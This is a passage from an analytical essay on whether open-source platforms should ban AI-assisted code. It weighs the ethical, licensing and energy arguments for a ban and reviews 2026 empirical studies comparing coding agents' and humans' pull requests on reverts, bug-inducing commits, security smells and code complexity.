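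*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers 281 policies on AI. The researchers searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, measured by the stars users give them. They looked in contribution guidelines, dedicated policy files and instructions for coding agents, and found rules about AI in 245 repositories. They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including Linux and Zig. They classified the policies by hand. When two of them independently classified the same 30 policies, they agreed on 90% of the labels.

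| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits AI in code contributions | 76.2% |
| Encourages AI in code contributions | 7.1% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

83.3% of the policies permit or encourage AI in code, usually with conditions. Where a policy requires a high level of human involvement, contributors must review, understand or test what they send, or be able to answer questions about it. Only three policies accept fully automated contributions. Posch is therefore wrong about banishment, but "heavily curtailed" is a defensible description of many policies that allow AI.

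An earlier study of 118 policies by the same researchers found that 78% were permissive. The larger sample shows no sign of a move towards bans, but it also covers less popular projects, so the rise to 83.3% may not reflect a change in attitudes. Robles and German also counted 42 bans, which made up 20% of their smaller sample.

These are percentages of policies, and the researchers found policies for only about 12% of the 2,000 repositories. Even if all 42 bans had come from those repositories, they would make up only about 2% of the total. At least one did not, since Zig's policy was one of the 36 additions. The main sample also leaves out projects that have moved from GitHub to hosts like Codeberg, and those projects may be more likely to ban AI.

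The popularity of permission doesn't show that it is the right policy. Hora and colleagues recorded what the rules require but did not measure what happened afterwards to the code, review time or the number of contributors. The policies are also very new. Of 92 dedicated policy files the researchers tracked among the 10,000 most popular repositories, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of the 92. Some maintainers may allow AI because they think it does no harm, others because they use it themselves or have given up on detecting it. What suits these projects may not suit smaller ones. The median repository with a policy in the main sample has 328 contributors, so it probably has more people to share reviews than a typical open-source project.

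If GitHub adopted SourceHut's rule, the 234 projects and organisations that permit or encourage AI-assisted code would have to change their policies or move. A project's own ban on AI doesn't force other projects to do either.

### Reasons that better code would not remove

People who support a ban on other grounds can accept everything that Torvalds and Ronacher say about judging code. They worry about what it takes to make and run the models, and about what happens to people when everyone uses them, so finding fewer bugs in the code would not change their minds.

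SourceHut's staff give energy use as their main reason for a ban. They grant that AI is useful, but argue that cars that run on fossil fuels are useful too, and most people still want to replace those to protect the climate. They think individuals make a difference when they control an institution, as the staff of a code host do. They say they don't take a stand on most other political questions they care about because they lack the knowledge to act wisely, but AI overlaps with software and open source, which they know well.

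The labour argument is partly about the people who help to train models. SourceHut objects that AI companies pay these people minimum wage to work in inhumane conditions in poor countries, on systems that take jobs from people in rich ones. In the KDE discussion, a supporter of a full ban wanted KDE to show solidarity with writers, artists and journalists as well as programmers. On this view, using the tool means taking part in an injustice, and a community can refuse to do that just as a shop can refuse to stock sweatshop goods.

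The licensing concerns are more specific to free software, and they do not depend on how well the code works. SourceHut cites chardet, a library that someone rewrote with a model, as an example of getting around a licence that requires modified versions to stay free. LPAR argues that Linux developers will be unable to enforce the kernel's licence in the United States if nobody can tell which parts a model wrote. Under US Copyright Office guidance, authors can claim copyright only in the parts of a work that a human created. LPAR admits that the courts have not settled the question.

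Finally, some people see working together as the purpose of a platform and software as one of the results. The same supporter of a ban at KDE wrote, "I want a more human world", and complained that generative AI erases the humanity of whatever it touches. Codeberg similarly fears that people will generate programs alone instead of improving shared ones. If a community exists so that people can learn from one another, even a perfect contribution from a machine doesn't serve that purpose.

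Projects that allow AI-assisted code often share some of this feeling, and many maintainers evidently object more to talking to a model than to merging its code. The policy at Nix, a tool for installing software, reads "Human communication must remain human." Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of the policies forbid AI in communication, such as comments and code reviews, and only 13.9% permit it. Nearly all the others give no guidance.

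One participant in the KDE discussion objected that energy use and corporate power are faults of particular companies, and that a small model running on a contributor's own computer has little to do with either. They noted that KDE doesn't protest against Microsoft by refusing code written on Windows. They also warned that a ban would hurt people who use AI to write in a foreign language or understand an unfamiliar program, and called the ban unenforceable. The ban's supporter had already conceded that enforcement would be difficult, but argued that even a badly enforced rule lets KDE take an ethical stand.

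Better code would not resolve these objections, but other changes might weaken some of them. Training a model only on code whose authors had agreed to its use would address part of the licensing complaint, and a model that ran on very little power would address much of the energy complaint. Neither change would satisfy someone who wants to collaborate with people.

### A test for mixed motives

Most platforms give several reasons for a ban at once, so it is hard to tell how much the ban depends on quality. One test is whether the platform would keep the ban if AI-assisted code were as good as the best human code. "As good" has to include being easy for other people to understand and correct, and having tests that catch real mistakes. Otherwise someone could defend the ban on those grounds and claim that the defense had nothing to do with quality.

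SourceHut's rule would stay, because its staff support it for mostly political and ethical reasons. Even very strong evidence about defects, in either direction, should make little difference to their decision.

GNOME would probably drop its rule if models wrote very high-quality code, since Rahmatzadeh meant it to last only until then. GNOME might still require authors to be able to maintain their extensions, but that isn't a rule about AI. Studies of code quality therefore matter a great deal for GNOME.

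The test only sorts rules by the kind of evidence that could overturn them. A rule that would stay isn't necessarily justified, since the other reasons for it may be bad. GNOME's rule may be justified now even if it won't last. The test also relies on people's stated reasons, which may not be their only ones.

It is harder to say whether Codeberg would keep its ban if AI-assisted code were excellent. Its Terms give two reasons for the ban, and only the one about harmful code would disappear. The uncertain copyright would remain, as would the cost of storage and the fear that people will stop working together. Reviewers would have an easier time, but they would still have to read the code. Judging by the announcement, the ban would stay. But Codeberg's members decided by vote, and the result doesn't show why they voted as they did. If 108 of the 358 members who supported the ban, about 30%,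 would have switched sides had the code been excellent, a majority would have opposed it.

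## Whether AI-assisted code has more defects and security flaws

The case for a ban on quality grounds assumes that AI-assisted code is worse on average than code people write unaided. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested this by comparing coding agents' changes on GitHub with people's, and their results conflict. Some found that agents' changes cause slightly fewer defects, while others found that they need fixing about one and a half times as often as people's. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers counted defects and which code they looked at.

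### How to count defects

Many defects go unnoticed for years, so researchers look for signs that someone has found one. The simplest sign is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier merged one. Reverts are easy to find because the commit message usually contains the word "revert", and they often mean that something went badly wrong. But maintainers sometimes revert a good change because their plans have changed, and a search for reverts misses faulty code that they rewrite instead.

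The SZZ method, named after the initials of the three researchers who devised it, starts from bug fixes and works backwards to the changes that made them necessary. A project's history consists of commits, each of which records one change. SZZ has four steps:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, usually by searching the messages for words such as "fix" or "crash".
2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
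3. For each of those lines, look up the commit that last changed it before the fix. Git, the program that keeps the history, has a command for this called `git blame`.
4. Label that earlier commit as bug-inducing.

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more, and in March a programmer writes this line:

```
if total > 50: delivery = 0
```

A customer who spends exactly €50 has to pay for delivery. In June someone changes `>` to `>=` and describes the change as a bug fix. SZZ finds the June fix, looks up the line's history and correctly labels the March commit. But if another programmer had re-indented the line in May, a simple version of SZZ would label the May commit instead. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes refinements that ignore formatting, comments and restructuring for this reason.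 SZZ also can't trace omissions, because a fix that only adds lines has no old line to look up.

Identifying which commits fix bugs also introduces errors. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, labelled 618 commits by purpose by hand. Labels from three language models matched the hand labels about as closely as two people's labels matched each other, but keyword rules did much worse and tended to count too many commits as bug fixes. One commit message began with "fix:" although the commit only tidied code style.

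Researchers often look for security flaws by searching code for patterns that tend to be unsafe, such as a password written directly into a program. A match, called a security smell, is a reason to look more closely but not proof of a flaw, since a password in a test file may protect nothing. Pattern matching also misses flaws that depend on context. For example, every line of a web page's code may look fine even though the page shows one customer's orders to another.

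### Five agents and a human baseline

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used reverts and security smells to study 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and covered 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars each. The study followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. For each one, it searched the messages of later commits to the most-changed file for signs of a revert.

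| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted | Odds ratio against humans (95% confidence interval) | Median lines changed, all pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3,035 | 11.5% | – | 52 |
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) | 96 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) | 76 |
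| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) | 61 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a revert were 11.5 / 88.5, or 0.130, for human pull requests and 6.1 / 93.9, or 0.065, for Codex. Dividing the second number by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.50, so the odds of a revert were half as high for Codex. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The confidence interval shows which values fit the data reasonably well. For Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, it includes 1, so their differences from humans could easily be due to chance.

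A ban on all AI-assisted code would treat the agent with the fewest reverts the same as the one with the most. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

The very high human revert rate is a reason to be careful with these numbers. In another study of open-source projects, described below, people's commits had revert rates between 0.9% and 1.6%. A pull request can contain several commits, which explains some of the gap. The gap may also exist because Kraishan searched for reverts by file, so a revert of somebody else's change to a busy file could count against a pull request that was fine.

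The other problem is that the human and agent pull requests come from different sets of repositories. The human ones come from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests come from those repositories. The revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 merged pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them come from repositories with no human pull requests in the study. Some projects revert changes more readily than others, so Codex's low rate may partly reflect where people use it.

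Rahman and colleagues found a problem of this kind in another of Kraishan's measures, the number of later commits to a file relative to the size of the original change. Kraishan found that Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor did better than people by this measure. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, accounting for differences between repositories, none of the five agents differed reliably from people. Rahman and colleagues did not repeat the analysis of reverts.

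Kraishan searched the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript lines added by 8,933 pull requests for patterns linked to eight kinds of security weakness. One pattern initially matched ordinary import statements too, which inflated its category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. After the correction, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's contained at least one match, or "security smell", an odds ratio of 0.63. Agents were less likely than people to write passwords and other credentials into the code (0.9% against 2.2%) and to use constructs that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%).

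Claude Code was the exception, with a smell in 9.5% of its pull requests. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, more than nine times the human median, and a longer change has more places for a smell to occur. Per line, Claude Code's rate was still above the human rate, but only by an amount statisticians would call negligible. Kraishan also analysed only 241 Claude Code pull requests, about 23 of which had a smell.

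### Tracing bugs back to agents

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) applied SZZ to 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, using data up to November 2025 from popular Python projects on GitHub. The researchers drew equal numbers from the same repository and period, a closer match than Kraishan's. They then split each repository's period of agent use into quarters. In every quarter, agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a bug-inducing commit, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and even then it was tiny.

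The SZZ tool they used makes many mistakes. In an earlier test by other researchers, only 39% of the commits it flagged had caused a bug, and it found 67% of those that had. Errors on this scale can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose 200 of 1,000 agent changes and 100 of 1,000 human changes caused bugs. The tool would find 134 of the agents' bad changes and 67 of the humans'. It would also flag about 314 harmless changes. If these were split evenly between the two groups, the tool would flag 291 agent changes and 224 human changes in total. The agents' bug rate would be twice as high but look only 30% higher. Since it would still look higher, these errors would not by themselves explain why agents came out slightly ahead.

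The share of agents' pull requests that contained a bug-inducing commit also fell between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents had improved or that reviewers had become more familiar with them. A simpler explanation is that people had less time to find bugs in the newer code.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for commits by agents. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They then compared how often this happened with the agent's share of all commits in the project. If Claude Code had made 30% of a project's commits, for instance, one would expect it to have made the commit before about 30% of the fixes. They found that Claude Code had made that commit about a third as often as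 expected, a ratio of 0.33. The ratios for two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, were 0.38 and 0.56.

This is a proxy for SZZ, since the previous commit to a file may have nothing to do with the bug. Khosravani and Mockus compared it with the line-by-line method on 357 pairs of fixes and files, and the two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an agent or a person was responsible. That agreement is limited support for the proxy, because two methods will nearly always agree when both trace almost every pair to a person. The proxy traced only 2.0% of the pairs (about seven) to an agent, and the line-by-line method traced 1.1% (about four).

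A more serious weakness is that the proxy counts only fixes by people. There is some evidence that agents fix most of their own bugs, and if so, the ratio omits those bugs.

In the study, Claude Code's commits were reverted less often than people's commits in the same projects (1.1% against 1.6%), but OpenHands's were reverted more often (1.38% against 1.03%). Aider had the lowest rate, 0.17% against 0.90% for people.

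The size of a change can also distort comparisons between agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used the static-analysis tool SonarQube to check 206 Python projects before and after agents' 1,210 bug fixes were merged. At least one new warning appeared after 13.2% of Codex's fixes, 26.0% of Devin's and 53.3% of Claude Code's, though Claude Code had made only 15 fixes. Larger fixes produced more warnings, and when the researchers divided the number of warnings by the number of changed lines, they found no statistically significant difference between the agents, though Cursor's rate remained somewhat higher than the others'.

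Of the 1,190 new warnings, 1,059 concerned maintainability and only 48 concerned bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of those 48 in its most serious category. Nearly half of the bug warnings were about calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which usually makes a Python program fail when it reaches the call. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people's fixes would have produced fewer warnings.

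### Studies that find more fixes after agents' changes

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) also used AIDev but got a less favourable result for agents. The researchers looked for pull requests that fixed an earlier one within 30 days. They treated a later fix to the same file as only a candidate, because it might have repaired something else. Two of them labelled a sample of candidates by hand, and a language model was then used to classify the rest. One of the researchers checked some of the model's classifications, and 90% of the accepted fixes they checked were real.

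In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of the agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This measures defects more directly than counting reverts or later edits, because each fix was checked to confirm that it repaired the original change.

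Still, the difference is about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests. A ban on agents would have avoided those 13 but also blocked more than 960 changes that needed no verified fix in the first month. Whether a ban would be worthwhile depends on how serious the defects were and how useful the other changes were, which the study did not measure.

The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes only among the pull requests in AIDev, which includes only a sample of human pull requests. People made 89.1% of the verified fixes to human code, while agents made 69.6% of those to their own code. The missing human pull requests would therefore contain more fixes to human code than to agents' code.

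Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes among the agents, 5.5%, but Kraishan, drawing on the same collection, found that it had by far the lowest revert rate. Perhaps maintainers tend to repair Codex's mistakes rather than undo its changes. A ranking of agents by one sign of defects may not hold for another.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, later commits changed or deleted agents' lines about as quickly as people's. But bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (confidence interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. When agents had written ten percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher.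 This doesn't prove that agents' code caused the corrections, since developers may use agents more when they are already repairing a project.

Another possible explanation is that agents work on parts of a program that are changing quickly anyway. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tests this idea with data from a company. Within seven days of an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which is not a sign of a defect. Once the researchers took this into account, the excess of fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Their data did not show whether a fix concerned the same code, so they call the result only suggestive. The explanation applies less well to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues'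 study, because they checked what each fix repaired.

To find out why studies of merged code disagree, Rahman and colleagues ran five published designs on the same 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 repositories. When they used Xia and Miller's design, the result depended on how they identified corrections. Agents' lines needed corrections at 0.68 times the human rate when the labels relied mainly on keywords, and at 1.37 times when language models assigned the labels. Neither difference was statistically significant. After adjusting for the language models' errors, they estimated that about 24% of later changes were bug fixes, whether the original code came from people, Devin or the other four agents.

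They also showed how easy it is to overstate the certainty of results when a study counts lines of code. One pull request contained 41.7% of all the lines that Devin had contributed, so what happened to those lines would greatly affect Devin's result, even though the data included hundreds of thousands of lines. In one analysis, treating every line as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow. Xia and Miller accounted for the dependence between lines when they studied corrections, which helps explain why their interval is so wide.

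The evidence is therefore weaker than the number of pull requests suggests. It gives no good reason to think that agents' merged code is several times as faulty as people's. But it could still be around 50% more faulty, which would be serious in software that handles money or medical records.

### Security flaws

Early research gave AI-assisted code a bad reputation for security. Pearce and colleagues, whom Kraishan cites, found that roughly 40% of completions from GitHub Copilot, then a completion tool, were vulnerable in security-relevant scenarios. These scenarios were meant to invite mistakes, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday programming. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) recounts a study by Perry and colleagues in which programmers given an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were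 more likely to believe it was secure. According to Kraishan, a similar study by Sandoval and colleagues partly contradicted this finding.

Companies have also published alarming figures. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding by Wessling that 45% of models' code samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. The figure appears to come from Veracode, which sells security testing and so benefits when customers worry about their code. The figure may still be right, but samples straight from a model can't show how often people would have failed the same tests, or how many of the flaws a reviewer would have caught. GitClear, which sells tools for analysing programmers' work, has reported that people revise AI-assisted code more often. Its reports measure revisions in aggregate across millions of lines, as Rahman and colleagues note, and people revise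 code for many reasons besides defects.

Studies of published code have a similar gap. Schreiber and Tippe searched 7,703 GitHub files whose authors had credited an AI tool and found at least one recognisable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python files. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that such studies have no human-written version of the same function to compare with. If 12.1% of handwritten files also had weaknesses, the finding would be a reason to check all code.

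Xia and Miller did compare agents with people, and their results contradict Kraishan's. They ran the security tool Semgrep on the files in each commit before and after the change. Relative to the amount of code changed, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as people and 1.51 times as many in the most severe category. They also introduced 1.10 times as many warnings about outside packages with known vulnerabilities.

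The two studies may conflict partly because they looked at different agents. More than half of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's data came from Codex, which had one of the lowest rates of security smells. Xia and Miller identified agents by the names and signatures in commits. Khosravani and Mockus found that Codex rarely leaves such traces, while Claude Code, which had the highest rate of smells in Kraishan's data, leaves many. The studies also used different measures. Kraishan mainly reported the share of pull requests with at least one smell from a short list of patterns, while Xia and Miller counted warnings per changed line using a much larger set of rules.

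The security of AI-assisted code may also depend on the programming language and the project. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares code that was probably AI-generated to similar human code and reports security differences that vary by language. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) investigates whether agents copy insecure code that is already in a project. Agents read the existing code before they write, so they could repeat its flaws in new code. If so, the same agent would write safer code in a well-kept project than in a neglected one.

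Codeberg's terms mention harmful code, but the evidence is too mixed to support the claim that AI-generated projects are generally more dangerous. It does support checking AI-assisted code for security problems before using it, which is also sensible for code written by strangers.

### Which code the studies examine

Agents and people don't get the same work. Kraishan suggests that people may give agents small, clearly described tasks, which would make the agents look better than they are. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' most common tasks included documentation, updates to outside packages, and tests, and a mistake in documentation rarely crashes a program. But Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 43.0% of agents' pull requests in AIDev and only 29.4% of people's. New code may well attract more fixes than small adjustments to old code, which would make agents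 look worse.

Even a single agent's mix of tasks can differ between pull requests and direct commits. Of Devin's clearly labeled pull requests, 45% were for new features and 27% were for fixes. Of its direct commits, 21% were for features and 46% were for fixes. Studies of its pull requests and of its commits could therefore reach different conclusions about its code because they captured different work. Comparing changes within the same repository, as several of these researchers did, doesn't solve this problem. Researchers would have to give the same tasks to agents and people at random.

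The human group also includes some AI-assisted code, because people often use a model without leaving any trace in the project's history. Xia and Miller note that this probably makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

Most of these studies also cover only merged code, which somebody had already decided to accept. Agents' pull requests are often not merged. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated that the chance of a merge was 43.0% for Devin and 84.3% for Claude Code, while people's merge rate was about 85%. Reviewers also wrote more comments on agents' pull requests, an average of 2.24 compared with 1.54 on people's.

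Suppose agents and people each submit 100 changes, and 40 of the agents' changes and 20 of the people's are faulty. If reviewers distrust agents and check the agents' changes more carefully, the extra scrutiny can hide this difference.

| Invented example | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty changes submitted | 40 | 20 |
| Faulty changes that reviewers reject | 32 | 10 |
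| Changes merged | 68 | 90 |
| Faulty changes among those merged | 8 (12%) | 10 (11%) |

If agents' submissions were faulty twice as often as people's, but reviewers caught nearly all the faults before merging, a study of merged changes would find almost no difference. The reviewers would have spent extra time catching those faults. Zig's maintainers complain about such submissions, and studies of merged code can't show whether they are right.

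In practice, the strength of this filter varies a lot. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Reviewers also reject changes for reasons other than quality. Another study, cited by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent.

Xia and Miller found some evidence that code review matters. In projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, later commits changed or deleted agents' lines at a higher rate relative to people's lines. For every ten percentage points more unreviewed merges, this relative rate was roughly 6% higher. The rate includes changes of every kind, not just bug fixes, and the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

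A maintainer who reviews every change can learn something from these studies about how agents' code performs after review. The studies are less useful to reviewers of a catalogue such as GNOME's, who see submissions before anyone has filtered them, and least useful to a code host such as Codeberg. Codeberg's announcement describes projects with a single developer and almost no users, which may have no reviewer at all. Kraishan, Cynthia and colleagues, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied projects with more than 100 stars, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues required at least 500. Generated programs that nobody has read may well be much worse than the merged code in these studies. But to justify a ban on grounds of defects, Codeberg would have to compare them with handwritten programs that only their developers had read.

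## Whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain

Code that works today may still be hard to understand or change next year, and defect counts don't measure this. Some studies measured how projects' code changed after their developers started using AI, and most found that it became more complex. Others gave finished code to a new developer or a coding agent and measured how well they could extend it. People did about equally well whether or not the original developer had used AI. Agents did somewhat worse when they started from code that an agent had written.

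### Separating a tool's effect from ordinary growth

Several of these studies count warnings from static-analysis tools such as SonarQube, which read code without running it and flag possible problems. Suppose a project had 200 warnings before it adopted an AI tool and 300 a year later. The AI tool may not have caused all of the extra 100, because the number of warnings grows as a program gets larger.

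Difference-in-differences deals with this by looking at similar projects that didn't adopt the tool.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the tool | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Similar projects that did not | 100 | 120 | +20% |

If the adopters' warnings had grown by 20% like everyone else's, they would have reached 240. They reached 300, which is 25% more, so the estimated effect of the tool is 25%. The two groups don't need to start at the same level. The researchers usually do this calculation with logarithms, where it becomes a subtraction:

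```
ln(300 / 200) − ln(120 / 100) = 0.405 − 0.182 = 0.223
e^0.223 = 1.25, or 25% more
```

The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the tool. If a team adopts an AI tool because it is about to write a big new version, warnings in its code would have risen anyway, and researchers will wrongly attribute the increase to the tool. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups were growing at the same rate in the months before adoption. If the rates differed, the result is doubtful.

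### What the complexity score counts

SonarQube also calculates cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. Instructions that simply run one after another score nothing. A condition or a loop adds one point, plus another point for each condition or loop that surrounds it, because the reader has to keep the outer ones in mind. This fragment of an online shop's program scores 6:

```
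for each order:                  +1
    if the order is unpaid:      +2
        if it is overdue:        +3
            send a reminder
```

This version does the same thing and scores 4. Its second line gets one point for the condition, one for being inside the loop, and one for the "and":

```
for each order:                            +1
    if the order is unpaid and overdue:    +3
        send a reminder
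```

By the same rules, the padded cleanup routine that annoyed GNOME's reviewer scores 2, and the short one scores 0.

A project's score is the sum of its functions' scores, so it rises whenever the program grows, even if the new functions are as simple as the old ones. A 40% higher score can mean that the code has become more tangled, that there is more of it, or both.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

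*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can change many files at once. The researchers found these projects by searching GitHub for the configuration files that Cursor users often add, and treated the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The projects were typically small, with a median of 51 stars and three contributors. The researchers compared them with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language and had been similarly active.

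In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. This gain disappeared after two months, but warnings and complexity scores stayed higher than expected, by an average of 30% and 41% respectively. The proportion of duplicated code did not change detectably.

The researchers then used a second model, which controlled more strictly for each program's growth, to follow how code size, warnings and complexity affected one another from month to month. With size held constant, Cursor no longer had any detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. So the Cursor projects had more warnings mainly because they had more code. The 9% is a better guide than the 41% to how much more complex the code had become for its size.

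In the second model, projects where complexity and warnings rose also tended to add less code the following month. This probably doesn't explain why the initial gain vanished so quickly, because the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated, and used it less.

A configuration file doesn't prove that anyone used Cursor much. But the effects on warnings and complexity were stronger in projects where the people who edited these files had also made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor was responsible.

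As in the studies of defects, the comparison projects probably contained some AI-assisted code too. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice at the time. A ban like SourceHut's would forbid all AI-assisted code, and the study can't show how maintainable the projects would have been without any.

### Projects that adopted coding agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used nearly the same method to study projects that had started accepting pull requests from coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. Each project had at least ten of these pull requests, and the first one marked the date of adoption. The study separated projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from those with earlier signs of an AI assistant in the code editor, such as Copilot or Cursor.

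| Change after the first agent pull request | Agent was the first AI tool | Project had an earlier AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied (comparison projects) | 401 (606) | 117 (73) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19%, not significant |

The two estimates for warnings are almost the same, but the second comes from far fewer projects. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about a 5% fall to about a 49% rise, so agents may have had no effect on warnings in those projects.

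Agents can't have caused all of the 43% rise in complexity in the projects with an earlier AI tool, because their complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before their first agent pull request. This weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence that agents write tangled code, since these projects didn't add code any faster than expected. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning", although they didn't find them often enough to suggest that the groups had been diverging for long. These projects may already have been growing more complex because of the earlier AI tool, or because their developers had begun a major piece of work and brought in agents to help with it.

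The projects with an earlier tool also ended up with 22% more comment lines relative to their code. Good comments make complicated code easier to follow, and the complexity score doesn't count them. But some of the added comments may merely repeat what the code does, so the 22% figure doesn't show whether the code became easier to follow.

### Instructions for the AI

An average increase in complexity may hide large differences between projects. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked which of the same projects had stored instructions or settings for AI tools alongside their code. Such a file might contain naming rules, a list of checks for the agent to run before finishing, or a description of how the program is organised. GNOME's downloadable advice for models, described earlier, is one example.

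In projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14%, respectively. If the files caused these differences, a platform could require good instructions instead of banning AI, but there are several reasons to doubt that they did.

The main problem is that the researchers sorted the projects by the instruction files they had in November 2025, at the end of the study. Among the projects with instructions where agents were the first AI tool, only 3.8% had them before the month of their first agent pull request. The rest added them that month or later, and a file can't improve code that an agent wrote before the file existed.

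The projects with instructions also had more stars, with a median of 174 compared with 55 for those without. Teams that write instructions may also review code more strictly, test it more thoroughly, or pay for better models, and any of these habits could keep complexity down. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of habits that influence the code equally before and after adoption, but not the effect of habits that matter only after adoption, such as reading agents' pull requests carefully.

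The timing of the instructions could also have made the gap look too small. If teams wrote them because agents had already made their code messy, some of the worst-affected projects would be in the group with instructions.

The gap may not be real. On the logarithmic scale, the two estimates for complexity are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. The difference is 0.187, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the estimates are treated as independent, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses, which seems right. A proper test would give an instruction file to a randomly chosen half of a group of projects before any of them started using agents.

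The three studies have some researchers in common and use SonarQube and nearly the same statistical method. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among three unrelated studies. If SonarQube's score is a poor measure of how hard AI-assisted code is to read, all three have the same problem. The Cursor researchers ask whether a score designed for human-written code is appropriate for AI-generated code.

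### More code but no more design flaws

SonarQube mostly checks the code inside individual functions. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, studied how the parts of a program fit together. They counted four kinds of design smells, which are patterns that tend to make a program harder to change. The most common by far was the cyclic dependency. For example, if the payment code relies on the customer code, the customer code on the email code, and the email code on the payment code, nobody can change or test one of them without considering all three.

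One study compared 74 Java projects that had visibly adopted AI tools with 77 that had not, from six months before adoption to six months after. The number of design smells rose by 1.1% relative to the comparison group, which could easily be chance. The amount of code grew by 12.8%, so the number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%.

An invented project makes the arithmetic clearer.

| Invented example | Before | After |
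|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 45,000 | 50,760 |
| Design smells | 135 | 136 |
| Smells per thousand lines | 3.0 | 2.7 |

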